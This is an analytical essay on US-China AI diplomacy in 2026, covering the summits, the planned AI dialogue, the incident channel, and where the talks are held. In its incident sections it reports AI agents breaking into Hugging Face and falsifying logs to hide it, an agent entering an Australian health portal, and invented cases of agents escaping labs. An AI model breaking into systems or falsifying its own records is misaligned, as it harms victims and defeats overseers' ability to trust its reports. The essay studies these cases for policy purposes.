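Trump's state visit to Beijing lasted from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) called it the first by an American president in nine years and judged that it had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two governments. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, was more guarded and referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation. The most concrete of these was a Board of Trade, which was to agree tariff cuts on goods that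 neither side considers sensitive.

According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the US and Chinese governments were planning an AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. On 20 September he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for several hours. Sedensky (2026) reported that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contained a single sentence on AI.

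Greer said the two sides had not discussed export controls in the AI talks, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Leaving the controls out probably made agreement easier, since a dispute over them had helped cause the Geneva dialogue of May 2024 to fail. The same officials were also negotiating over trade, so Beijing could raise its complaint there.

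Before Xi came to Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The summit ended on 25 September with an agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both governments' descriptions of the agreement, which differed slightly in wording.

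| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "Established" | Agreed "on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council kept "AI" in its English text. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the September talks as the first.

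The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

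In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said both sides expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

The presidents met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. Xi asked Trump to work with China to "prevent security risks associated with AI", according to Xinhua, as quoted by Rediff. Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in his APEC remarks. In its account of the meeting, Beijing promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option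 to contain chip row*.

The next day, back at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of what these would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out. The two positions are consistent if Trump objects mainly to rules that many countries write and is willing to consider rules he negotiates with Xi alone. In that case, a third country would have very little part in the drafting.

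Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December. As of early December, the summit had not yet taken place. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, quoted sources who said Washington had hollowed out the G20 agenda. The United States did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026) ("Trump excludes the heads of the IMF and World Bank from the G20 summit").

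### Whether the dialogue met, and what the channel covers

There seems to be no public record that the AI dialogue had held a separate session by the end of November. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November.

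The incident channel was also unfinished. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a way to share information about serious incidents, but its scope and operation were still unclear. Neither government appears to have named the office that would send or receive a warning.

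Bessent has given the best indication of what Washington wants it to cover. In New York he spoke of national security incidents. He has also said the two sides could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups.

### Where the two sides negotiated over trade

The same two governments often met in third countries in 2025, when they were trying to end a tariff war. The five main negotiating rounds that year, all led by Bessent and He, took place outside the United States and China.

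| Date in 2025 | City | Position of the host state | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May | Geneva | Neutral | Large tariff cuts for 90 days |
| 9–10 June | London | NATO member | A plan for carrying out the Geneva deal |
| 28–29 July | Stockholm | NATO member since 2024 | Talks on extending the truce |
| 14–15 September | Madrid | NATO member | An outline deal on TikTok |
| 25–26 October | Kuala Lumpur | Non-aligned | An outline for the presidents to approve |
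| 30 October | Busan (Trump and Xi) | American treaty ally | A one-year truce |

China accepted American allies as hosts for four of the six meetings. As in the missile talks of 1969 to 1972, the hosts provided buildings and security, and the two delegations negotiated the terms themselves.

Neither government has publicly explained in detail why the AI talks moved to each other's cities, but the timing suggests possible reasons. In the spring of 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145%, and each government claimed that the other had asked to talk. An official who flew to the rival's capital would have seemed to be giving in. By September 2026, the presidents had exchanged one visit and were about to exchange another, so He's trip to New York needed no special justification.

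Trade negotiators also handled the AI talks. Bessent and He were already meeting about tariffs and added AI to the agenda. A separate AI delegation might have chosen Geneva again. Because the talks left out export controls, neither side had to make a painful concession on the other's territory.

Much of the shift away from third-country hosts may be due to which countries happen to host the annual summits. In 2025 South Korea hosted the APEC leaders and South Africa hosted the G20. In 2026 China hosts APEC and the United States hosts the G20, so two of the presidents' four expected meetings would have been on one side's territory whether or not they wanted neutral ground.

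The two sides still sometimes met in third countries. Bessent and He held talks near Seoul in May 2026, days before Trump flew to Beijing, so the preparation for the year's first summit followed the 2025 pattern.

### The technical work behind an incident channel

A treasury secretary and a vice-premier can agree that a channel should exist, but they cannot decide which events it should cover. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government first needs a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents. Without one, it has nothing to pass on. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new bodies.

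Experts already disagree about the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both suggestions to two real incidents the press reported in 2026 and two invented ones.

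| Case | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise | Yes | Depends on the damage |
| An OpenAI agent gets into an Australian government health data portal | No, because Australia is neither country | Probably not |
| Invented: an agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and shuts down an American hospital | Yes | Yes |
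| Invented: criminals use an American model to plan a biological attack, and police stop them | No | No |

Under the first rule, Washington would have to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face attack, although the attackers and the victim were both American. It might well refuse, since the details would show how an American model breaks into computers. The last case falls outside both rules, yet it is close to one of the dangers Bessent named. Officials could cover it by adding near misses to the rules, but then each side would have to describe the weapon its model had helped design.

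Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because governments treat accidents very differently from attacks. She thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or something equally critical.

Scientists and officials from other countries could do some of this groundwork by publishing a set of invented incidents and asking American and Chinese engineers which ones deserve a call. If the two groups agree on most cases, the governments have a draft threshold, and if they don't, negotiators know where they differ. The Singapore exchange has drafted agreed definitions before. The two governments could also do this themselves, but their officials would be reluctant to tell each other which cases worry them.

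### Who checks whether a warning is true

Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power company and Washington reports that the agent escaped during a test. Beijing has to decide whether that is true or a cover story for an American attack. A telephone line can carry Washington's explanation but gives Beijing no independent reason to believe it.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, the records a computer keeps of its own activity, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. Even an honest government that relied on those logs could pass on a false account.

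An investigator from a third country might help if both sides gave it the evidence. It would have to get copies of the developer's records, compare them with the attacked company's, and publish only whether they match the official explanation. This would give the investigator the independent information that makes a third party most useful, but it would also reveal how the attack worked. After a serious incident, Washington and Beijing would probably not trust any state's investigators with that knowledge unless they had agreed on the procedure beforehand.

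Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tension is high, depending on how the two sides protect sensitive information. If one government uses a warning to find a weakness in the other's networks, the other will put very little in its next warning.

### A call from states outside the talks

A channel between Washington and Beijing gives other affected countries no right to a warning. In the Australian case, the agent came from an American company and the victim was an Australian public agency. As an American ally, Australia would presumably hear about such an incident by other means, but a country without close ties to either power might learn about it from the news.

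In September 2026, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. More than 20 countries, including Singapore, backed it, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's short report does not list the United States or China among the backers, mention a response from either, or explain who would exercise the control or how.

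Trump said that month that he wanted to leave AI where it was, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up. Chinese officials dismissed American technology executives' calls to pace development as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported. The Nordic leaders may want limits on how fast companies build new models, which both governments had already objected to, or something closer to tests and emergency controls, which the dialogue that Washington and Beijing were setting up partly covers.

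Tan Kiat How, the Singaporean minister of state, offered a more modest version on 24 September. He proposed that countries agree on when a test result should trigger extra safeguards and on sharing information about serious failures. He also wanted communication channels "that remain open, even when competition is intense". Small states could set up such a reporting system among themselves without waiting for the two powers. They would learn about incidents on their own networks, but the companies that know most about the models would still answer mainly to Washington and Beijing.

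Finland hosted the 1969 missile talks in Helsinki, and Norway hosted secret negotiations between Israelis and Palestinians. Both are NATO members. They are also leading a campaign to get the two powers to accept a proposal, which makes them a less obvious choice to host talks on it.

### Whether direct talks make hosts redundant

Direct talks can move faster than hosted ones. Bessent announced the American proposal for an alert mechanism on 20 September, and the two presidents agreed to a channel within five days. By contrast, scientists in Singapore took a year between editions of their non-binding text. A host is also another government that might overhear or leak. Washington and Beijing already have embassies, secure lines and officials who know each other. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that the alert mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

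A third-country host probably could not have got more out of Washington and Beijing either. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and a better venue would not change that.

The case for keeping a fallback is that the arrangement depends on the personal relationship between Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge, but he has only two years left in office. Bloomberg's account of the meeting lists more immediate dangers. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The Congress elected in November takes office the same month, and Democrats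 in it are expected to press for tighter export controls. Any of these could lead one government to cancel a round of AI talks, and either might also cancel one to protest something unrelated.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce "the need for presidential intervention in every dispute". By that measure, the Board of Trade, which has met and plans a working group on agriculture, is ahead of the AI channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. An unofficial dialogue can keep that habit going when officials are not speaking, as the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings did after 2024. However, its members cannot send an official warning about an escaped agent.

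Sceptics of third-country hosts seem right that official talks don't need one while relations are good. But when relations were bad in 2025, Washington and Beijing moved their talks to third countries, and they will probably need to again. A fallback is much more useful if it is arranged before relations worsen. A third country could agree now to provide rooms and a secure line if the direct channel closes, and the two governments could accept quietly, without admitting that they expect to fall out.

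If Trump and Xi keep meeting at APEC and G20 summits, they will do so in third countries in 2027, when Vietnam hosts APEC and Britain takes over the G20. Switzerland's AI summit that June, before either of those meetings, will give officials from both sides an ordinary reason to be in Geneva.
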